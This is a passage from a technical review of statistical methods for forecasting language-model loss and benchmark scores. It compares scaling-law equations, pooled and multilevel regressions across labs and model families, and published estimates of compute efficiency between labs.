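h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

T counts all training tokens, including repeats, and D counts only the unique ones. (This δ is an exponent, unrelated to the one in the Huber function.) L₀ is the loss of a model that assigns every token equal probability, about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. The terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, where a model memorises its data instead of learning general patterns. The overfitting term grows with N, so under this equation a larger model can do worse when the data is fixed. The equation reduces to the Chinchilla law when h is small, overfitting is negligible and no data repeats.

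Bryant and Liu compared this equation with five others on four experiments of their own and five published grids of language models. They ran two tests, leaving out roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute in one and the runs with the most unique data in the other. The table gives root-mean-square errors from the high-compute test, converted to approximate percentages of the loss. The Muennighoff equation gives repeated tokens less and less value, and the Farseer equation lets the effect of data depend on model size.

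| Data | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff | Farseer | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Muennighoff runs, mostly repeated data | 9.3% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Gadre runs | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Porian runs | 9.8% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Farseer runs | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| TinyStories, simple children's stories | 16.7% | 7.9% | 12.7% | 18.3% |

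Their equation had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 comparisons across both tests. In the high-data test, its errors on the five published grids were 0.7% to 4.6%, compared with 1.5% to 11.4% for the Chinchilla law. A law with breaks in its slope, which they fitted to a single input, had errors of 6.7% to 12.7% on those grids in the high-compute test. The Gadre result is the least reliable, because each test left out only four runs. TinyStories is a more serious exception because it has the heavy repetition that the equation was designed for, yet the Chinchilla law, which ignores repetition, did slightly better there in the high-compute test.

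The new equation predicts better, but it does not make the constants more certain. Fitting it to the Chinchilla runs gives a floor E between 0.42 and 1.88. Besiroglu and colleagues used the simpler law on nearly the same data and estimated E as 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. That standard error comes from a bootstrap with the equation held fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about which equation is right. The overfitting term also contributes 64% of h in the middle of the Chinchilla grid, although no data repeats there. When T equals D, this term is a second way to describe the effect of more data.

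Uncertainty about E matters little when forecasting a model just beyond the data, but it matters a great deal for a distant one, where the other loss terms are close to zero. Lourie and colleagues showed this in *Small-Scale Experiments* by fitting the law to separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed closely near the data, then diverged toward very different floors. For a long extrapolation, it makes sense to report forecasts from several equations alongside the bootstrap interval. Bryant and Liu also describe conformal intervals, which use errors on runs not used in the fit.

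### From loss to task scores

Loss is convenient for a lab choosing between recipes, but most people want to know what a model will be able to do. Forecasters commonly predict the loss from compute, then convert it to a task score using a curve fitted to smaller models.

Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined the second step using Gadre and colleagues' results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line after the loss was transformed, for example by exponentiating it. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to fit.

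The 39% depends on the models as well as the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project, and show three whose trends changed. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other, which used different answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with a better range of models or a different question format, though a forecaster cannot know which in advance.

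Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss is part of the problem. Their team at Apple fitted scores directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing scores zero, and C is training compute. The equation gives an S-shaped curve, as the logit line does, but the two differ for weak models. Suppose ten times more compute raises Q from 50% to 71%. After another tenfold increase, the equation gives 84% and the logit line 85%. But at a hundredth of the compute that gave 50%, they give 6% and 15%. Forecasts that start from very weak models will therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve.

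Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted curves for 12 benchmarks to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The direct fit had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors in predicted loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss to scores. Another table in the paper lists an average error of 4.7% for the direct fit, so its advantage may be smaller than the main comparison suggests. Errors varied by task, from 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4% on the programming test LBPP.

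These results are compatible with the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, and they kept tokens per parameter fixed. They also note that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that differs by task. A direct fit looks like the better choice for a modest extrapolation when a lab already has models that score clearly above chance. There is much less evidence that forecasts work for a task that every small model fails, or for an extrapolation by a factor of 100.

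### Equal loss at different labs

The two-step method needs a stable relation between loss and scores. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how losses on different datasets and tasks move together. They found that the pretraining data determines the trend, while model size, training settings, the tokenizer and even large differences in architecture generally have little effect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues build on this result by assuming that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data is unchanged. They tested this on only two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and found that both followed the same trend on several easy tasks.

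Under that condition, a lab can use loss to compare architectures or optimizers on the same data. Comparisons between labs are harder because labs rarely train on the same data. Measuring every model's loss on one shared text puts the numbers in the same units, but the choice of text can still decide the result. Lourie and colleagues found this in 2025 when they compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4 text, and C4 looked better when they measured it on code.

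Changing the training data can also affect task scores more than any reasonable adjustment for loss would account for. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with only C4 as training data, several general tasks still followed the direct law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A curve fitted to their original models, whose data included code and mathematics, would not have predicted those scores.

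A forecaster therefore should not use one lab's curve to convert another lab's loss to a score. The same applies within a lab when it changes its data mix between model generations, and further training for chat or reasoning can also change the relation between loss and score. Fitting scores directly to compute avoids the conversion, but differences in data then change the level a of each lab's score curve, and possibly its slope b. A forecaster cannot measure the size of these effects from runs of a single recipe, because those runs all use the same data.

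## Choosing between a pooled curve, separate curves and a multilevel model

To measure how much labs differ, we need runs from several labs and have to decide which parts of the curve they share. Let x_ij be the log10 of training compute in FLOP for run i of lab j, and let y_ij be the run's score in logits. The error e_ij is the difference between y_ij and the curve's prediction, and σ is the standard deviation of these errors. The equations below use x_ij − 24, so the level a is the expected score at 10^24 FLOP.

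| Model | Equation | Labs it can forecast | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | y_ij = a + b(x_ij − 24) + e_ij | Any, with the same forecast for all | Labs hardly differ, or most have only one or two runs |
| Separate fits | y_ij = a_j + b_j(x_ij − 24) + e_ij | Labs with runs at several scales | The lab of interest has a long series of its own |
| Lab fixed effects | y_ij = a_j + b(x_ij − 24) + e_ij | Labs in the record | The target is a known lab, and slopes are similar |
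| Random intercepts | y_ij = a + u_j + b(x_ij − 24) + e_ij | Any | There are many labs, and efficiency is unrelated to compute |
| Random intercepts and slopes | y_ij = a + u_j + (b + v_j)(x_ij − 24) + e_ij | Any | There are many labs, several with a wide range of compute |

In the last two rows, u_j and v_j are lab j's departures from the average level and slope. They come from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations τ and τ_b. Setting both to zero gives a central forecast for a lab outside the record, and τ and τ_b determine how much wider its interval should be.

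Fixed effects give no such forecast. An analyst could treat the estimated constants as a sample of labs, but their spread would be too wide because it includes noise. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 between labs and 1 between runs within a lab, and each lab has two runs, the estimated constants will have a standard deviation of about 0.87.

The choice between random intercepts and random slopes matters more the further the forecast extends. If τ is 0.4 and τ_b is 0.2, the standard deviation across labs is 0.4 logits at 10^24 FLOP but about 0.9 logits at 10^28. A model with only random intercepts would keep it at 0.4, so its interval for an unseen lab at 10^28 would be much too narrow.

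*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its main results with a pooled regression of a general capability score on log compute and release date, with no term for the lab. The regression estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 20 a year (95% interval 7 to 40). According to the paper, better methods and larger training budgets arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

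Mertens and colleagues, who do include lab constants, attribute a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to shared progress between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. The two regressions use different models and scores, so the lab constants may explain little of the gap between their estimates. But lab efficiency can be correlated with compute, just as release date is, and a pooled regression cannot separate their effects.

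### Slopes within labs and between labs

An invented example shows how large this problem can be. Three labs follow the curve y = 0.8(x − 24) + u with no noise. Lab A is the most efficient, with u = 0.4, and uses the least compute. Lab B has u = 0, and lab C has u = −0.4 and uses the most compute.

| Lab | log10 compute of its runs | Scores in logits | Forecast at 10^28 FLOP from its own line |
|---|---|---|---|
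| A | 22, 23, 24 | −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 | 97.3% |
| B | 23, 24, 25 | −0.8, 0, 0.8 | 96.1% |
| C | 24, 25, 26 | −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | 94.3% |

Within each lab, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 logits. The lab averages are −0.4, 0 and 0.4 logits at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, so the slope between labs is only 0.4. A pooled fit averages the two slopes, weighting each by the squared spread of log compute within labs or between lab averages. Both weights equal 6 here, so the pooled slope is 0.6. At 10^28 FLOP, the pooled forecast is 91.7%, lower than the forecast from any lab's own line.

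A fixed-effects regression recovers the slope of 0.8 because it compares each run only with other runs from the same lab. A random-intercepts model also compares labs with each other, since it assumes that u is unrelated to compute. It multiplies the weight of the between-lab comparison by σ²/(σ² + nτ²), where n is the number of runs per lab. If the fitted values were τ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, that factor would be 0.34 and the estimated slope 0.70. With 25 runs per lab over the same spread of compute, the estimated slope would be 0.78. The bias is therefore worst for labs with few runs, which most need a multilevel model.

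The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a remedy in 1978, which is to add each group's average as a further predictor:

y_ij = a + b(x_ij − 24) + g(m_j − 24) + u_j + e_ij

Here m_j is the average log compute of lab j's runs. In the example, b is 0.8 and g is −0.4, so the between-lab slope, b + g, is 0.4. The estimate of b now depends only on comparisons within labs, as it does with fixed effects, but the model can still forecast an unseen lab.

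That forecast requires a value for the new lab's average compute. If the lab's only run is at 10^28 FLOP, m_j is 28 and the example forecasts 83.2%. A new lab with the same average as lab C would get 94.3% for a run of the same size. The difference comes from a pattern among three labs, extrapolated to a thousand times the largest lab average, so it deserves very little confidence. For a known lab, m_j should stay at its past value. Recalculating lab C's average to include the planned run would lower the forecast from 94.3% to 92.4% without justification.

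It is unclear how strongly efficiency and compute are correlated among real labs. Mertens and colleagues regressed developers' efficiency on the average compute of their models, relative to other models of the same period. Efficiency is a multiplier on compute, set to 1 for small developers, and it was 6.6 lower for developers whose models used ten times as much compute. This estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. They suggest that repeated experiments are easier at small scale, which would produce a negative correlation. The correlation could also be positive, because efficient labs may find it easier to raise money for compute, and in that case the pooled slope would be too steep.

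Their own slope of 0.79 is not purely a within-lab slope either. Only ten major labs have separate constants. The other 687 models share three constants, one each for small, medium and large developers, with size measured by the average compute of a developer's models. This grouping is a crude version of Mundlak's remedy, and it allows a forecast for a new small developer using the constant for its group. But differences between developers within each group still affect the slope.

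### How a multilevel model shrinks a lab's estimate

A lab whose models lie above the common curve may be efficient or lucky. A multilevel model allows for both by keeping only part of the lab's observed departure, which is the average distance of its runs from the common curve. The share it keeps is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the true variance between labs and σ²/n is the variance of the noise in an average of n runs. Suppose τ is 0.5 and σ is 1, and a lab's runs average 0.6 logits above the curve.

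| Runs from the lab | Share of its departure kept | Estimated departure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.43 |
| 25 | 86% | 0.52 |

With two runs, the noise variance is 0.5, twice the true variance of 0.25, so two thirds of the variance in observed departures is noise. As τ approaches zero, the estimated differences between labs shrink to zero and the model becomes a pooled fit. The estimates approach those from fixed effects, with no shrinkage of each lab's departure, as τ becomes very large.

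The formula assumes that runs are independent. If a lab's 25 entries are fine-tunes of one base model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent runs. The lab should then keep 24% of its departure from the pooled curve rather than 86%.

Slopes shrink in the same way. The model keeps approximately τ_b² / (τ_b² + σ²/S) of the difference between a lab's own slope and the average slope, where S is the sum of squared distances of the lab's log compute values from their mean. A lab with three runs, each a factor of ten apart in compute, has an S of 2. If τ_b is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the model keeps 24% of the difference, so a lab whose own slope is 0.4 steeper than average gets an estimate about 0.1 steeper.

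Romanou and colleagues used a model with random intercepts and slopes for families:

logit(p) = β0 + b0_f + u_l + w_q + (β1 + b1_f) · log P + β2 · c + β3 · c · log P

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The terms b0_f and b1_f are family f's departures from the average level and slope, u_l depends on the language, and w_q depends on the question. P is the parameter count, and c is 1 when the question is in its original language and 0 when it is in English. The average slope β1 is 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.73. The interval is wide despite the very large number of answers because the slopes come from only six families.

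The multilevel model shrinks the family slopes toward their average less than it should. On questions whose answers do not depend on region, Apertus improved so little between its two sizes that a line fitted to it alone has a slope of about 0.03. The multilevel fit raises that slope only to 0.08, while the six families average 0.33. It therefore keeps more than four fifths of the gap between Apertus and the average, even though it has only two Apertus models to go on.

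The likely reason is that the equation has terms for family, language and question, but none for the individual model, so every answer from Apertus-70B counts as separate evidence about how the Apertus family scales. If that one training run had gone badly, the regression would attribute the result to the family.

Cai and colleagues leave out the same term. They give each family a random set of skills and add a common effect of model size and training tokens, which together determine a model's expected score on every benchmark. Two models from the same family with equal size and training tokens therefore have identical abilities, and any difference between their scores must be noise that is unrelated across benchmarks.

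The within-lab differences that Mertens and colleagues found make this hard to believe. A random term for each model would fix the problem in both cases and correctly widen the intervals for small families.

### Estimating the spread from a handful of labs

The shrinkage formula needs τ, and the number of labs limits how precisely an analyst can estimate it. The table shows the best case, in which the analyst knows each lab's constant exactly and finds a standard deviation of 0.5 among them. The last column applies the shrinkage formula with σ = 1.

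| Labs | 95% interval for τ | Share kept by a lab with two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 to 1.44 | 15% to 81% |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.91 | 19% to 62% |
| 50 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 26% to 44% |

With five labs, the data barely constrain the shrinkage, and noise in the constants makes this worse. The usual estimate of τ² is the variance of the lab averages minus the part due to noise. With two runs per lab, a true τ of 0.5 and σ of 1, this estimate is zero or negative about 38% of the time with five labs and about 26% of the time with ten. Software typically reports a negative estimate as zero, which turns the model into a pooled fit even though the analyst didn't choose one.

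A Bayesian analysis avoids the zero by starting from a prior, a distribution for τ that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. With few labs, the prior has a large influence on the result. For the five labs whose known constants have a standard deviation of 0.5, a flat prior on τ gives a median estimate of 0.65 and a 2.5% chance that τ is above 2.1. A half-normal prior of scale 0.3, which favours small differences, gives a median of 0.45 and a 2.5% chance that τ is above 0.75. Both priors are defensible, so a forecaster with so few labs should report results under each.

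Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, while the number of models in each family stays fixed. With only ten families, this gives limited assurance that the estimates are close to the true values.

More elaborate models have more variances to estimate. Hardy and colleagues include random terms for architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment choices, and for the combinations of these factors, which gives 14 variances besides the residual. Their equation has no term for compute, so it can divide the variation in leaderboard scores among these factors but cannot extrapolate to a larger model.

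Narrower intervals are not evidence that pooling has worked. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, tested this on 40 simulated groups of eight words, for which the true values were known. It fitted a hierarchical model to each group, then fitted the same model with the same priors to a single word from that group. Sharing information between words narrowed the intervals, but the experiment could not rule out that they missed the true values too often. With 40 trials, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a moderate shortfall would be hard to detect. The group size of eight is close to the number of major labs in most scaling datasets.

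### Hierarchical Gaussian processes

All the models so far assume a straight line in logits. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, and it needs no fixed equation. The analyst specifies how strongly the values at any two points on a curve tend to agree, and the data determine the shape. In a hierarchical version, the groups share a curve g and each has its own curve f_j around it:

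g ~ GP(0, k_g)

f_j ~ GP(g, k_f)

GP stands for a Gaussian process with a given mean and covariance. The functions k_g and k_f set how smooth the curves are and how far they can deviate from their means. The estimated curve for a group with few observations stays close to g, which is the same shrinkage as before, applied to a whole curve.

*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 loss curves from small language models. The models covered every combination of five widths and six depths, and each trained for one pass over 10 billion tokens of web text. Models of the same width formed a group. The preferred method also gave each width a hidden variable, so that some pairs of groups could be more alike than others.

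In one test, Schram and colleagues left out the curves of the five largest models and predicted them from the others. Their hierarchical model had an average error of 0.12 nats, compared with 0.18 for a simpler hierarchical Gaussian process and 2.70 for a Bayesian neural network. The neural network is a weak baseline with so little data, because its errors are about as large as the final losses. The main comparison also leaves out an ordinary power law for loss, which most labs would use. The results therefore support the richer hierarchical model over the simpler one, but they don't show that either is better than a power law.

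Schram and colleagues call the two levels "exchangeable", meaning that models can be grouped by depth instead of width. This differs from the exchangeability of labs. Grouping by depth lowered the error for the five largest models from 0.12 to 0.08 nats, although both figures varied considerably between repeated fits. Either order works, which is unsurprising because the grid crosses width with depth and neither is nested in the other.

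They also estimated a scaling law from the predicted and observed curves together, and repeated this ten times. The table compares these estimates with the law from the full grid, for three choices of which models to train.

| Share of the grid's compute used | Estimated slope of log loss | Variation over ten fits |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 | ±0.002 |
| 34% | −0.052 | ±0.005 |
| 85% | −0.059 | ±0.006 |
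| 100% (full grid) | −0.056 | |

The choice that used the least compute gave the most repeatable slope but also the least accurate. Its error is more than six times the variation between fits. That variation measures how much the slope changes when the analyst repeats the fit, so it should not be read as an interval for the true slope. It is more useful for choosing the next run. When Schram and colleagues trained the model whose predicted performance varied most between fits, they got scaling laws about as accurate as those from training the largest models first, with less compute.

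The language models in these tests all came from one recipe. Two further tests used translation models, with groups based mainly on language, and the hierarchical method again had the lowest average error. Neither test provides much evidence about forecasting across labs, where the data, tokenizer and training settings all change together.

### Networks trained on simulated curves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, instead share information between curves by training a transformer on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, generated by a program they wrote. The transformer learns to take the early part of a curve and predict a probability distribution for the rest. It can then forecast a real curve in one pass, with no fitting.

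The network learns which curve shapes are likely from simulated curves, much as a multilevel model learns this from the other labs' curves. Some simulated curves fall smoothly, and some have one to three breaks where the slope changes. Others fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as double descent, which sometimes appears as models or datasets grow. The network has no information about which lab or family a real curve comes from.

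Lee and colleagues compared the network with standard equations on several collections of real curves. The table shows the average errors, converted to approximate percentages. The flexible power law can start flat before falling, and the broken power law can change slope partway.

| Curves | Power law with a floor | Flexible power law | Broken power law | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 from image classification | 8.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
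| 44 from language tasks and small GPT models | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 192 from Choshen and colleagues' collection | 5.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| 16 with double descent | 11.4% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The network had the lowest error in all four collections, but not on every task within them. On BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks, a shifted power law's error was 0.9% and the network's was 2.0%. On machine translation, the broken power law's error was 1.8% and the network's was 2.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that these curves are so simple that training on complicated shapes makes the network less accurate on them. An earlier network of the same type, built for ordinary learning curves, had an error of 2.9% on the third collection, so the specialised simulations made little difference there.

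That collection is the most relevant to language models, but its curves show performance against the amount of training data. The network was mostly predicting a model's later results from its earlier ones, which is easier than predicting the performance of a larger model that nobody has trained.

Lee and colleagues also tuned the simulations by hand until the artificial curves looked like real ones from various fields. If those real curves included the ones used in the tests, the results make the method look more accurate than it is. On double descent, removing the breaks and rises from the simulations roughly doubled the error, from 3.4% to 7.1%, so the network depends heavily on which curve shapes the simulations include.

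The network's probabilities are better than those of the other methods on most collections, but still not good. Lee and colleagues measured the squared gap between the probability stated for an interval and the share of outcomes that fell inside it. On Choshen and colleagues' curves, this averaged 0.06 for the network and 0.10 for the next best method. An average of 0.06 means a typical gap of about 25 percentage points. If they calculated the gap separately for each curve, even well-calibrated intervals would show some gap, because errors along one curve tend to have the same sign.

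The network's intervals also leave out the important risk that a steadily improving model will depart from its present trend. In the network's training data, whenever the visible part of a curve was falling, the hidden part contained no new break. Lee and colleagues excluded such breaks because allowing for unpredictable ones produced very wide intervals and poor forecasts.

### When simple pooling is better

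A simpler model often forecasts better than a more realistic one because it has fewer constants to estimate. Economists face the same problem with data on many firms or countries, and *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) describes it as a trade-off between estimation uncertainty and parameter heterogeneity. If labs differ, a separate slope for each lab is right on average, but it may be so noisy that it is further from the truth than a common slope, which is wrong for every lab.

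When every lab has the same number of runs at the same spacing, a common slope has a smaller expected squared error than separate slopes exactly when τ_b is less than σ/√S, the standard error of one lab's own slope. Runs from the major labs scatter by about 0.5 logits (σ). With three runs a factor of ten apart, the threshold is therefore 0.35, a little under half the average slope of about 0.8.

Suppose ten such labs have true slopes that vary by 0.2, and one of them plans a run with 1,000 times its average compute. The table shows the typical forecast error from the slope alone and what that error means for a central forecast of 80%.

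| Slope used | Typical error in logits | Range around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's own slope | 1.06 | 58% to 92% |
| Common slope | 0.66 | 67% to 89% |
| Multilevel slope, with τ_b known | 0.60 | 69% to 88% |

Sharing the slope removes more than a third of the error, and the multilevel model adds only a small further gain. That gain shrinks, and can disappear, when the analyst has to estimate τ_b from the same ten labs. Cai and colleagues similarly argue that the approach of Ruan and colleagues fits and predicts poorly because it uses so many separate coefficients.

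The case for pooling the level is weaker. An average of three runs has a standard error of 0.29 logits, so ignoring a lab's own level is better only if τ is below 0.29. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, 0.29 logits corresponds to a 2.3-fold difference in compute efficiency, and labs probably differ by more than that. Pooling the level also brings back the bias in the three-lab example if efficiency and compute are correlated.

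For a known lab with a few models, a sensible default is a common slope with a separate level for each lab. Shrinking the levels helps most for labs with one or two runs. Random slopes are worth adding when several labs have runs that span a wide range of compute. With fewer such labs, a forecaster can still use the common slope for the central forecast and widen the interval using a plausible value of τ_b.

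## How much scaling curves differ between labs and model families

A forecast that uses one slope for every lab assumes that labs differ only in level, so a lab's advantage is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at any scale. If slopes differ, that multiple changes with scale. Suppose labs A and B score the same at 10^22 FLOP, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 logits at lab A and 0.6 at lab B. At 10^26 FLOP, lab A is 0.8 logits ahead, and lab B would need about 21 times as much compute to match it.

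Public records are enough to show that scaling curves differ in level between labs and model families. They are much less informative about slopes, because measuring a slope takes several models of different sizes from the same lab or family.

### Families that convert compute into shared capabilities

Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The scores are so closely related that three weighted combinations of them capture about 97% of the variation, and a single general combination captures nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues treat these combinations as measures of underlying capabilities, and relate each one to training compute:

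S = θ_f · log(C) + ν_f

In Ruan and colleagues' equation, S is the capability, θ_f is the slope for family f, and ν_f is the family's level. They describe families as varying only in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities. Each family has its own slope, so that efficiency can change with scale.

Within a model family, general capability follows a straight line in log compute, with an R² above 0.9. This supports the form of the equation but doesn't show how similar the slopes are across families, because steep and shallow lines can fit equally well. A small family can also produce a high R² by chance. Three points of noise give an R² above 0.9 about 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for five points.

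Ruan and colleagues also tested predictions on stronger models left out of the fit. They used only models weaker than Llama 2 7B to predict performance on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly. They also predicted the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step, and from self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, and describe that prediction as precise.

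Each prediction starts from the target model's scores on standard benchmarks and never uses its compute, so these results don't test whether families share a slope. This is how Ruan and colleagues could include GPT-4 without knowing how much compute OpenAI used. Two models with the same benchmark scores get the same forecast even if one took ten times more compute to train. The method is useful for predicting how a finished model will do on a harder test. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained still requires the family's slope and level, usually estimated from three to five models.

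### A common slope with a level for each family

Sloth, a method by Maia Polo and colleagues, drops the separate slopes for each family. As Cai and colleagues describe it, Sloth represents each model by a small number of skills. Each skill is the sum of a constant for the model's family and the effects of model size and training tokens, which are the same for all families. One version of Sloth also learns the shape of the curve that turns skills into scores.

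Cai and colleagues, whose team includes Maia Polo, keep the common slopes but draw the family levels from a normal distribution. Their equation for a skill is

θ = α_l + β₁ · log(s) + β₂ · log(t) + β₃ · log(s) · log(t)

where α_l is the level of family l, s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. They fitted it to 285 models on 12 benchmarks, with four skills corresponding to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning.

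The family levels have a standard deviation of 1 by construction, so the fitted slopes show how much compute a typical difference between families is worth. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, and increase both in the same proportion. One standard deviation between families is worth about 5 times the compute in mathematics and 6 times in each of the other three skills. (This calculation uses natural logs, with s in billions and t in trillions, which reproduces the best mix of parameters and tokens that Cai and colleagues report for instruction following.)

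A family's level can also differ from one skill to another. Cai and colleagues compared the Yi-1.5 family with Yi-1.5-chat, a version further trained for conversation. The chat models are clearly better at following instructions, but the two families differ little in the other skills.

The assumption of a common slope is partly necessary because most of the model families are too small to estimate a separate slope for each. Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base, so their 285 models come from 170 families, an average of 1.7 models each. They list family-specific slopes as future work and suggest that base models and their further-trained versions may gain differently from added parameters or tokens.

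Cai and colleagues tested their method, Sloth and several simple regressions on ten large models. The table gives average errors in percentage points across the 12 benchmarks. For Sloth and their own method, it shows the version with the lowest error, which makes both look slightly more accurate than they are.

| Method | Separate level for each family | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | No | 14.2 |
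| Parameters and tokens | No | 11.0 |
| Compute with family constants | Yes | 4.8 |
| Parameters and tokens with family constants | Yes | 6.1 |
| Sloth | Yes | 5.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | 7.1 |

Cai and colleagues write that their method "slightly underperforms" the regression on compute with family constants. "Slightly" understates the gap, since their method's error is nearly 50% larger and the regression does better on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. The exception is the mathematics test, where their method's error is 3.4 points and the regression's is 8.2. The regression probably fits most benchmarks more closely because it gives a family an independent level on each one, while in their method the levels all depend on the same four skills and so move together.

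It is unclear how any of these methods obtained a level for the test families. The appendix states that Cai and colleagues excluded both the test models and their families from training, but it gives no rule for setting the level of an excluded family. They could have used the average family's level, but the regression's error on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was only 2.6 points. An error that small would be surprising for families with no data, so each family's smaller models probably helped to set its level.

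In their main test of prediction intervals, Cai and colleagues kept smaller models from the same families as targets such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B in the training data. Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed score. The error table is therefore more reliable evidence about larger models in a known family than about new families.

With that caveat, differences in level between families matter a great deal, since adding a constant for each family to the regression on compute reduced its error by two thirds. No method in the table gives each family its own slope, so the comparison doesn't test whether doing so would improve the forecasts further.

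### How far labs differ in efficiency

Mertens and colleagues group models by lab instead of family. Their regression uses one slope, 0.789, for all labs, so all differences between labs go into the lab effects. They convert an effect to a multiple of compute by dividing it by the slope and raising 10 to the result. For example, shared progress in the latest period has an effect of 0.692 logits, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5.

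The table applies this conversion to the labs. The comparison group is small developers outside the ten major labs.

| Lab | Effect in logits | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
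| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 |

The 61-fold difference that Mertens and colleagues report is therefore between the most efficient labs and small developers. Among the ten major labs, the widest gap is about 27-fold. The estimated effects for these ten labs have a standard deviation of 0.36 logits. Part of that is estimation error, so the true spread between major labs is probably smaller.

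The compute factors also depend heavily on the slope. At the slope of 0.467 that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models, the same 1.412 logits would correspond to about 1,000 times the compute. At their slope of 1.096 for smaller models, the factor would be 19.

An error in the slope can look like a difference between labs. If the true slope were one standard error (0.192) lower than the estimate, the effect for a lab whose models use about 3,000 times as much compute as those of small developers would be about 0.67 logits higher. This probably explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have such large standard errors. Their models use far more compute than those in the comparison group, so any estimate of their efficiency depends on the slope being right across a very wide range of compute.

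The factors also depend on which compute is counted. Mertens and colleagues looked for the model from a major lab that scored at least 15% with the least compute. Early in the data, it was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. The regression attributes about half of the improvement to the change of lab. However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained. With 10^21.4 FLOP, a lab could train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure seems to leave out the training of the larger model. If so, some of Nvidia's apparent efficiency comes from compute it used earlier.

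### Variation within a lab

Individual models differ more than the major labs do. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the major labs' models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. That gap is equivalent to about 1.27 logits, so if a lab's typical model scored 50% at some level of compute, models at the 10th and 90th percentiles would score about 35% and 65%.

The residuals reflect specialisation, choices made in further training, and luck. They also reflect any change in a lab's efficiency over time, because each lab has one constant for the whole period. Specialisation seems to matter a lot in mathematics. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap within labs was 186-fold.

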